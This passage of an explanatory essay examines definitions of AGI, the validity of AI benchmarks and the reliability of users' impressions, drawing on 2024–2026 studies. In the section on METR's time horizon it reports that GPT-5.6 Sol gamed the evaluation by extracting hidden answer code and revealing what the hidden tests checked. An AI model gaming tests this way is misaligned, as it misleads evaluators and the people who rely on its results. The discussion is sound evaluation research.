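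### What remains when nobody may say "AGI"

The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested a test for whether a dispute is only about a word. The two sides stop using the word and see whether they still disagree.

Without the term "AGI", Agüera y Arcas and Bach would probably have little left to argue about. Both know that language models can attempt an open-ended range of tasks and need a great deal of text in training. They mainly disagree about which of these facts should determine whether the models count as AGI.

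Marcus and Brockman might still disagree. One could ask them whether a company can give Astra a vague assignment, leave it alone for three months and use the result. Marcus would presumably say no. If Brockman also said no, their argument would have been mostly about the word "AGI". If he said yes, they would disagree about what Astra can do, and a company could help to settle that by trying it.

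Walsh's prediction is also an empirical claim, which one can test by looking for a trivial task that Astra fails. But finding one wouldn't settle whether Astra is AGI, because Brockman could accept the result and say that a few odd failures don't matter. People who use the word "AGI" easily confuse the facts about the eight-year-old with the choice of definition.

### One attempt to score the definitions

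*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* carried out a similar exercise on evidence from 2024 and 2025, before Astra. Its author, J. E. Aguilera Briones, developed a procedure called DAF-AGI for judging how well a definition can settle public disputes. It rates each definition on five questions. Can people turn it into a test whose result they would agree on? Does it require breadth? Is it clear whether the system must act on its own? Does it specify exactly which standard or people the system must match? Does the same rule give comparable results over time?

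He then applied the definitions to the claim that current systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| Type of definition | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear on comparison | Stable | Was the claim upheld? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better performance on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if one accepts the choice of tasks |
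| Economic (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided |
| DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No |
| Range of human abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Efficient learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

The claim could be certified only under the performance-based definition, which had the lowest ratings. Aguilera Briones thinks the claim is persuasive because it borrows the demanding phrase "a well-educated adult", which suggests somebody with a full set of human abilities, including a memory that lasts from one day to the next. But to meet the claim, the system only has to beat that adult on tasks the claimant chooses.

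This is a good diagnosis, but the ratings are weaker evidence than the table makes them look. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring, and he says nobody has tested whether other people would reach the same ratings. He also wrote the claim, as a summary of what he considered a common argument, and built the performance-based definition as a general type instead of taking it from a particular author. A definition from a particular author might have scored better. Chen and colleagues, for instance, say in advance which kinds of performance count.

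The results are also out of date. He rejected the claim under the efficient learning definition partly because the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24% of a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and Astra has since scored 95% on that benchmark. Anyone repeating the exercise now would need another reason to reject the claim, such as ARC Prize's point that its games are closed and have fixed rules.

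He takes seriously the objection that the stricter definitions require the wrong things. On this view, a system that does most of what educated adults are paid to do may not also need their kind of memory. He considers this a legitimate argument for preferring one definition to another, and says people should make it openly and admit what they stand to gain from the verdict. Following his own rule, he says he would benefit professionally if institutions adopted his programme.

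### Narrower terms bring the choices back

Critics often suggest replacing "AGI" with something more specific. Ethan Mollick tried this in November 2026 in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, his One Useful Thing review of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. He defined AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. This definition excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. By this standard, he judged Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI.

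Mollick's narrower definition is clearer about whether AGI needs a body and which humans to compare it with, but it uses "most" twice. Suppose there are 100 tasks with 100 experts in each. A system that matches 51 of the experts on 51 of the tasks, and nobody on the rest, meets the definition, though it matches the expert in only 26% of all comparisons. If "most" means nine in ten both times, the system has to match the expert in at least 81% of them. The definition also leaves unclear whether a task counts if the system needs help with it.

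His trials also did not remove the need for judgement. He told Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas, then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to find upcoming park and water projects that equipment sellers might want to know about. This is impressive, though how much of an expert's work it represents is debatable. Suleyman's test would count only the money earned, which is a precise measure but depends a lot on luck and the state of the market.

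Replacing "AGI" with "superintelligence" doesn't help either. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that the proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Two days later Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun answered that we still don't have cars that can drive themselves in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

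The argument over Astra had started again under a new name. Musk and LeCun could accept each other's facts and still disagree, because Musk was judging AI by the best thing it had done and LeCun by something ordinary it still couldn't do.

### What a vague word can still do

Vague words often mark real differences. People who disagree about whether a man of 185 cm is tall still agree that a man of 200 cm is tall and a man of 165 cm is not, and nobody proposes abandoning the word over borderline cases. On this view, "AGI" is a useful term, and Astra is hard to classify because it lies between the clear cases.

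But people who disagree about where "tall" begins still put men in the same order. With AGI, they may not agree on which system is closer, because there are several scales. In November OpenAI released a successor to Astra, and thezvi, in *AI #197*, judged that it had the intelligence but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness". Someone who cares about hard problems could reasonably say that the new model is closer to AGI than the old one, while someone who cares about daily work could say that it is further away. So "closer to AGI" means little unless the speaker says which ability they have in mind.

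How much this matters depends on what people want the word for. Aguilera Briones designed his ratings for settling disputes, and says that a definition meant for coordination, forecasting or early warning would need different strengths. Two researchers who both say they work on AGI can learn roughly what the other cares about, even if they would classify Astra differently. A government that wants early warning of dangerous systems can also accept a loose definition, because a false alarm may do much less harm than missing a dangerous system. A school can start changing its exams without any definition, as Bauschard recommends, since students can already use Astra for homework whether or not it is AGI.

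## What a benchmark score shows about performance outside the test

A government or school that doesn't use a definition of AGI still has to find out what a system can do, and benchmark scores are usually the first evidence available. Most benchmark questions matter little in themselves, because somebody already knows the answers. A score is useful mainly if it helps us predict how well the system will do other work.

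Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 questions about contract law. Someone who concludes from this that it is generally capable has made at least four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The model would get about 90% of similar questions right | A fair sample of questions, correct answers to mark against, and no earlier sight of either by the model |
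| It is good at legal reasoning | Evidence that a model can't do well by other means, such as recognising familiar phrases |
| It would do well at a lawyer's research | Results from actual legal research, or a tested link between the scores and such results |
| It is generally capable | Results from many different fields and working conditions, including those where failure seems likely |

Even the first claim is uncertain. If someone drew the 100 questions at random from a large pool, 90 correct answers are consistent with a true success rate of about 83% to 94%, so another model that got 93 right might be no better.

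### Construct, content and predictive validity

Psychologists faced this problem long ago because they wanted to test things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, is intended to probe reasoning, but a model can also fail a problem because it misreads the question or makes an arithmetic mistake. Its makers gave their own model a calculator to reduce arithmetic mistakes. Researchers can gather further evidence of construct validity by checking that scores correlate more strongly with scores on other reasoning tests than with scores on tests of something else.

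Content validity concerns whether a benchmark's tasks cover all the important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to handle. A model could therefore do very well on AIME and still struggle with large numbers. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a larger example, an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions against the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. The tendency to make things up accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage, while no questions concerned self-replication or evading human oversight.

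A test has predictive validity if its scores predict how a system will perform in real use. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jung and colleagues gave language models questionnaires that psychologists had written for people. Models with high scores for sexism tended to have high scores for racism too, as theory predicts, which looks like good evidence of construct validity. But the questionnaire rankings did not match rankings based on the models' behaviour in corresponding tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. A company that used the questionnaire to pick the least sexist model could have chosen one that behaved in a more sexist way than the models it rejected.

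### What 29 reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

The best evidence on how often benchmark makers deal with these questions comes from *Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). They narrowed 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then examined each one.

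About 78% of the papers defined the ability they meant to measure, but 48% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. About 53% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

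A benchmark can measure the right thing even if its makers never showed that it does. The reviewers also had to use their own judgement, and when two of them coded the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review covered conference papers up to 2024, so it left out many of the tests that companies and nonprofits publish themselves, which may be better or worse.

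Still, based on these results, when we read that a model has reached a record score for "reasoning", the benchmark more likely than not lacks an agreed definition of what it measures. There is also roughly an even chance that its makers gave no argument for why the tasks measure it. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, and were more doubtful only about interpreting it as a test of logical reasoning.

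### Why sound steps may not make a sound chain

Reynolds argues that the chain from score to use could still fail even if researchers did all this properly for every step. He uses the term "projectibility" for whether a result supports a particular conclusion about unobserved cases. He takes the idea from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that any set of observations fits several rules that predict different outcomes for the next case.

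In one of his examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of invented citations in drafts from an application that searches for its own sources. These results don't show that the lawyers' final memos will nearly always be right, because the benchmark didn't test searching and the lawyers checked only the citations they could see. If the application overlooks an important case in 20% of its searches, a fifth of the memos will be seriously defective even though both results are correct.

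Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools searched trusted databases. When researchers tested two of the leading tools, they found hallucinations in their answers to more than 17% of queries.

In that example the two studies measured different things, which a careful reader could notice. The inference can also fail when they measure the same thing. Suppose a high-scoring system produces 20 defective drafts and a low-scoring one produces 80, and reviewers catch 90 of the 100. If they caught 90% from each system, they would miss two from the high-scoring system and eight from the low-scoring one. But the low-scoring system might mostly invent citations, which are easy to spot, while the high-scoring one mostly leaves out cases. The reviewers could then have caught all 80 of the low-scoring system's defective drafts and only 10 of the high-scoring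 system's. They would miss ten from the high-scoring system and none from the low-scoring one, so a law firm that relied on the benchmark would choose the wrong system.

(Caban proposes a simpler rule, that losses at each stage of an evaluation multiply. If three stages preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of the "valid signal", only 42% remains. He presents this as a rough guide. It helps to show that small problems can add up, but Reynolds' examples suggest that a single percentage can't describe a join between studies that measured different things.)

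People rely on such chains all the time. Firms hire lawyers who passed an exam, and nobody checks each step from the exam to the finished memo. This works reasonably well because firms have long experience of how people who pass the exam perform at work. They have little experience with each new model, which may fail in different ways from the last.

The problem is worse for AGI, because "general" includes tasks that no test covered. A model that passes tests in law, mathematics, programming and spatial reasoning may be generally capable, or it may only be good at short tasks with a familiar layout and all the information supplied. Either would explain the passes, and adding a fifth subject in the same format wouldn't show which is true. A long task with missing information would be a better test, even in one of the original four subjects.

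Reynolds leaves open the possibility of building a chain. Researchers can test each join, and the conclusion then holds as far as the tested chain extends. A firm can also skip the benchmark and try the system on a few hundred of its own cases. The firm then learns what it needs to know, but little about whether the system is AGI.

### Faulty questions

The claim about similar questions is the easiest of the four to support, but it is often wrong too. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, contains 500 problems from real software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and tries to repair the code, and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI built the test in 2024 by having three experts review each candidate problem from an earlier version, to remove the bad ones.

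OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Of these, 82 (59.4%) had serious faults. In 49, the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. For example, one test called a function named "get_annotation", a name missing from the description, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

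Those 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Faulty problems therefore made up most of the remaining fifth of the test.

OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review put the figure at 27.4%, and human engineers put it at 34.1%.

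By then the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so the best model must have passed broken tasks making up at least 10% of the benchmark. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass, but the reviewers gave this as the main fault in only 4% to 9% of all tasks. The model must have passed others by guessing what the hidden tests required or by already knowing it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored history.

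Mathematics problems have clearer answers than programming problems, but FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems written by expert mathematicians, had even more errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 correction addressed errors in 42% of the problems, fixing 135 and removing 12, which left 338. If every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored 58% on the old version.

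Wrong answer keys and overly strict tests can make models look worse than they are, while lenient tests can make them look better. Caban cites a review of ten benchmarks for AI agents that found faulty tasks in seven of them. On one set of airline booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38%.

### Contamination and training towards the test

A model may also have seen the questions before. Benchmark makers often take material from public websites, which developers also use for training. OpenAI first noticed this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One task required an option called "edit_only" that wasn't specified in the description. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the software's makers had probably added this option around version 4.1, which could only have come from outside the task.

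OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies over as many as 15 turns to see how extensive the problem was. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task for at least some tasks, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only a task's identification number.

This proves that the models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points, and the best score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, so contamination could in principle explain a gain of that size, but not most of the 80.9%. OpenAI's conclusion that further gains no longer reflected real improvement is plausible for the last few points, but would be an exaggeration if applied to the benchmark's whole history.

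As with the pelican test, keeping the questions secret doesn't stop developers from training for that type of question. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, report a suspicion that developers choose training examples that closely resemble SWE-bench problems. Training on such examples may teach the model something about repairing software, though less than the score suggests. Bean and colleagues point out that training for a test can happen without bad intent, because researchers who keep trying to improve one score will keep the methods that suit that test.

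Choosing which results to publish has a similar effect. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the results for its Llama 4 models were "fudged a little bit" because the team used different models for different benchmarks. Even honest selection inflates scores. If a company tests ten equally good versions of a model and chance moves each score by about 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average.

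Branford and Kraft also criticise the arrangement behind FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to much of it, but neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI disclosed this until OpenAI announced o3's score. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. They say that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". That goes too far, since nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise, and Epoch AI now discloses the funding and the access. But the secrecy was still a serious fault, because it left readers in 2024 with no way to judge how much the score was worth.

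### How the scoring rule moved one result from 11 hours to 270

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known attempt to express ability in a unit that people understand. METR estimates how long each of a set of software tasks takes a skilled person, then runs a model on all of them. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

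Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so a model with a ten-hour horizon has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person ten hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns that a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can run for ten hours.

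In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, its early submissions contained code that revealed what the hidden tests checked.

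| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each rule is defensible. Counting cheating as failure makes sense because someone who hires a programmer and gets a stolen answer has not received what they paid for. But it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating avoids treating them as either failures or successes, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success shows how well the model reaches the goal by any means, which may matter to someone worried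 about dangerous systems, but it shows little about the model's skill at software.

METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared with it. That conclusion may well be right, but outsiders can't fully check it. METR also noted that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even the 11.3 hours partly reflects how METR wrote its tasks.

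Less dramatic choices about scoring also affect comparisons between models. In November, OpenAI said its new GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that the measure gives partial credit, and that Astra's score covered 122 tasks while Fable's covered 113. If Fable scored 60% on its 113 tasks, its score on all 122 could be anywhere from 56% to 63%. It would be fairer to compare the models on the 113 tasks they both completed.

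### Half the time or four times in five

A system's horizon is much longer at 50% success than at 80%. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures quoted at the start were 12 hours and 70 minutes. If METR's type of curve describes Astra's results, b is about 0.6, and the horizon is about 5 minutes at 95% and about 20 seconds at 99%. We shouldn't trust the last two numbers much, because a curve that fits the middle of the data can be badly wrong at the ends. But they show why a system with a 12-hour horizon at 50% may still be unfit for work that has to be right.

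The success rate a system needs to be useful depends on how hard its results are to check. Suppose a job takes a person 10 hours, and the person redoes it from scratch whenever the system fails. If checking takes 1 hour, the person spends an average of 6 hours per job at a 50% success rate (1 + 0.5 × 10) and 3 hours at 80%, so the system saves time at either rate. If checking takes 6 hours, the averages rise to 11 and 8 hours, so the system saves time only at 80%.

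Real work may also be harder than the test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than forecasts based on METR's chart predict. He says the length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's own work also grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. He attributes this partly to benchmarks being made up of tasks chosen because they are easy to mark.

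This seriously challenges the chart's predictive validity, but it weakens the forecasts more than METR's measurements, which are meant to describe only METR's tasks. However, people tend to give better models harder jobs, so the horizon measured in the company data could stay flat while the models improved. Giving old and new models the same real jobs would avoid this problem.

### When the best systems reach the top of the scale

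A benchmark that almost every leading model passes can't show which of them is better, or how much better the next one will be. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased its number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By February, even the larger set was "nearly saturated", according to METR's progress report (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

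Test makers can respond with harder tasks. In November, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of the same name that covers eleven fields, from chip design to law. The best model scores 12%. That low score leaves plenty of room to measure progress, but it doesn't show how far models are from AGI, because the makers chose the difficulty. They also chose fields likely to be valuable to AI companies' customers and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance, so the benchmark doesn't represent GDP despite its name.

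Evaluators can also ask a narrower question and use several kinds of evidence. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR used five difficult tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, alongside other evidence. Five tasks are too few for a meaningful average, but an evaluator can study each attempt closely. The result then depends more on the evaluator's judgement. Anthropic could also review and edit the text before METR signed it off.

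### What scores do show

These faults don't necessarily make benchmarks worthless, though critics sometimes write as if they do. The studies of a general factor found that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. If scores mostly reflected faulty questions and leaked answers, results on different tests would be unlikely to agree, unless the same leaks affected them all.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this agreement to combine many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models that took different tests. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A trend that steady is hard to explain by luck or by one company gaming one test, but it could partly reflect all the companies training harder for all the tests. Because the index consists of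 benchmarks, it also can't show by itself that models have improved at anything else.

A single index also hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. But in software engineering, Astra gets 164 and Fable 167. A company that wants help with programming would choose the weaker model for that work if it went by the overall score.

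A model's average score on a benchmark can stay nearly the same while its scores on individual questions change much more. Reynolds cites a study that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and compared the results across 32 pairings of models and benchmarks. In the median pairing, the average score changed by less than 1 point, but scores on individual questions moved by almost 7 points. So although the stable average is good evidence about the whole set, it is poor evidence about any particular question a user may care about.

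Faults in a benchmark affect models' scores more than their ranking. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, scores rose but the order of the models stayed broadly the same, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). This makes sense, because a wrong answer key penalises every model that finds the right answer. Benchmarks are therefore more reliable for comparing models than for showing that a model has reached a given level, such as 90%, but most definitions of AGI require a system to reach a certain level.

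The audits also show that people can find and repair a benchmark's faults. OpenAI published examples of faulty problems that any programmer can inspect, and criticised tests on which its own models had done well. AI models now make such audits easier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* says that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and people then checked the findings.

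But publishing a test makes it easier both for outsiders to correct and for developers to train on. Epoch AI keeps all but 12 FrontierMath problems private, so most people have to trust its answers. One of its newer benchmarks avoids this trade-off by using mathematical problems that nobody had solved. By the end of October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of them, and Epoch AI reports that every solution appeared after the latest date covered by the tested models' training data. The models can't have memorised a solution that didn't yet exist, and anyone can use a computer to check the proofs for many of the solutions. Few jobs outside mathematics and programming produce work that a computer can check so completely.

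## How far users' impressions can be trusted

When a computer can't check a system's work, a person has to judge it. Most people with a view on what AI can do formed it by using a system and noticing what it got right. Psychologists have long studied when this kind of judgement is accurate, though mostly in professionals like doctors, firefighters and recruiters.

In 2009 the psychologists Kahneman, known for showing how intuition goes wrong, and Klein, known for admiring experts' intuition, tried to find out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they report that, to their surprise, they agreed most of the time. They describe skilled intuition as recognition, in which a situation reminds a person of what they learned from earlier ones. This works only if the environment is regular enough that some cues go with some outcomes, and the person has had enough practice,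 with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

Nurses in one newborn intensive care unit met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. People who forecast political events many years ahead meet neither. In a long study by Philip Tetlock, highly educated experts did no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

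A person's confidence doesn't show whether the conditions hold. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, even when that information is sparse and poor.

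### When formulas predict better than experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts from simple statistical formulas. The judges predicted outcomes such as students' grades and whether patients would become violent. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the judges had. A later review by Grove and colleagues covered 136 studies. The formulas did better in 63, the judges did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no clear difference.

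Formulas are more accurate than people largely because people are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality tests, then built a formula for each clinician that imitated how that clinician weighed the test results. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It used no information the clinician didn't have, but it always gave the same answer to the same case.

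Meehl's formulas predicted outcomes that somebody later observed, such as whether a student passed. Kahneman and Klein say that a useful formula needs a reliable way to measure the outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions that won't soon change. Nobody can observe whether a system is AGI, so nobody can fit a formula to predict it. Meehl's result therefore doesn't show that benchmarks are better than users' impressions for this question, although benchmarks also apply a fixed rule. His result applies better to narrower questions, such as whether a system's reports will need correcting. A simple record of past corrections might well predict that better than an experienced user's impression.

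### Which conditions users of AI meet

Whether a user meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions depends on what they are judging.

| What the user judges | Are there reliable cues? | When does the user learn of a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a program runs | Yes | At once |
| Whether a summary is accurate | Some | Only if they read the original |
| Whether AI saved them time | Few | Rarely, because they do each task only once |
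| Whether a new model is better than the last | Some | Slowly, and its maker may replace it first |
| Whether a system is AGI | Unknown | Never |

Kahneman and Klein say that most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. An auditor may be excellent at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing fraud. Someone who has learned exactly which bugs to give an AI system may have no skill at judging its legal advice, and may not realize this.

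Users also judge language models by cues they learned from people. A clear, detailed answer from a person often signals knowledge, but a language model can write one about something it has invented. Kahneman and Klein describe how people unknowingly replace a hard question with an easier one. When asked to guess the final grades of a student who could read fluently at four, most people choose grades about as impressive as the early reading, though the two are only weakly related. Similarly, a user trying to judge how capable a system is may instead be judging how well it writes.

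General ability is difficult to judge even in humans. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that lists personnel selectors and college admissions officers among the professions in which experienced people perform poorly.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

METR tested one of the judgements in the table, whether AI saves its users time, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether AI could be used for each task. When allowed to use AI, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude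 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Beforehand, the developers expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had done so by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take a long time. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged the effect of AI, which they couldn't observe because nobody does the same task both with and without it. Outsiders' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting AI to reduce task time by 39% and machine learning experts by 38%.

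Screen recordings show that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the results and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken ease for speed, though Becker and colleagues consider the evidence about ease unclear.

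Tyler Cowen, who had declared o3 to be AGI after using it, thinks people should discard the study. According to TBPN, he objected that it had only 16 data points, and that the only participant with earlier experience of AI had become more productive. The second point is wrong as reported, because 93% of the developers had used language models before and 44% had used Cursor. He may have meant the one developer with more than 50 hours of practice in Cursor, who was 38% faster according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*. That single result could easily be luck, but Becker has acknowledged that practice may matter. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, he said the recordings showed generally reasonable prompting, while participants described skills they had gained through use, such as narrowing a task that the model couldn't handle. If such skills only help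 after a lot of practice, 16 people are too few to show it.

The small sample seriously limits what the trial shows about programmers in general. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. But even a 2% slowdown would mean the developers were slower while believing they were much faster.

Cowen also says that AI has halved the time he needs to prepare for a podcast. The trial is a reason to doubt such estimates, including his. He could still be right, because he often has to read about unfamiliar subjects, and AI slowed the developers less on tasks they knew less well. Becker and colleagues warn against applying their result to new projects or unfamiliar code. The same disagreement came up in the discussion of *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter argued that the worst time to look for reasons to dismiss a study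 is when it shows your own memory to be wrong. Someone replied that the greater danger was people applying the result to kinds of task and models that were not in the trial.

### METR's second attempt

METR (2026) started a larger experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Across more than 800 tasks, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

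METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, even though METR offered them $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, so the study couldn't measure the benefit of AI on those tasks. One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours by hand.

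Users may therefore have been right by early 2026 that AI made them faster. That wouldn't show that their impressions had become reliable, since the developers of early 2025 reported a gain when there was none. METR's belief that the gain is now larger rests partly on conversations with participants, so it isn't fully independent of their impressions. The developers' refusal to work without AI is somewhat better evidence because they gave up pay, but people also give up money to avoid tedious work.

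In a later survey of AI use, METR (2026) asked separately about gains in speed and in the value of work. Separating the two is sensible because a developer might spend longer on a task and produce something better, or build a tool they would never have started by hand. METR calls surveys a useful complement to other evidence, but a flawed one, mainly because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

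### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

Users also form impressions of how human a system is. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported an experiment that Chen and colleagues used to argue that AGI has arrived. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not Chen's co-author Leon Bergen.) The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. In the 1,023 games the researchers analysed, the typical conversation had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

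Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a 19-year-old introvert who likes video games, uses some slang, mostly replies in fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much about the world. The table shows how often interrogators took each machine for the human.

| System | Students | Online workers | All |
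|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without giving it any new ability, and even told it to show less knowledge, so the interrogators can't have been judging mainly by ability. Jones and Bergen agree that the test measures how humanlike a system seems and doesn't measure intelligence directly. They also argue that tricks of style can't explain the whole result, because GPT-4.5 had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. GPT-4.5 did have to hold a sensible conversation, but the real person could also lose for superficial reasons, such as writing stiffly.

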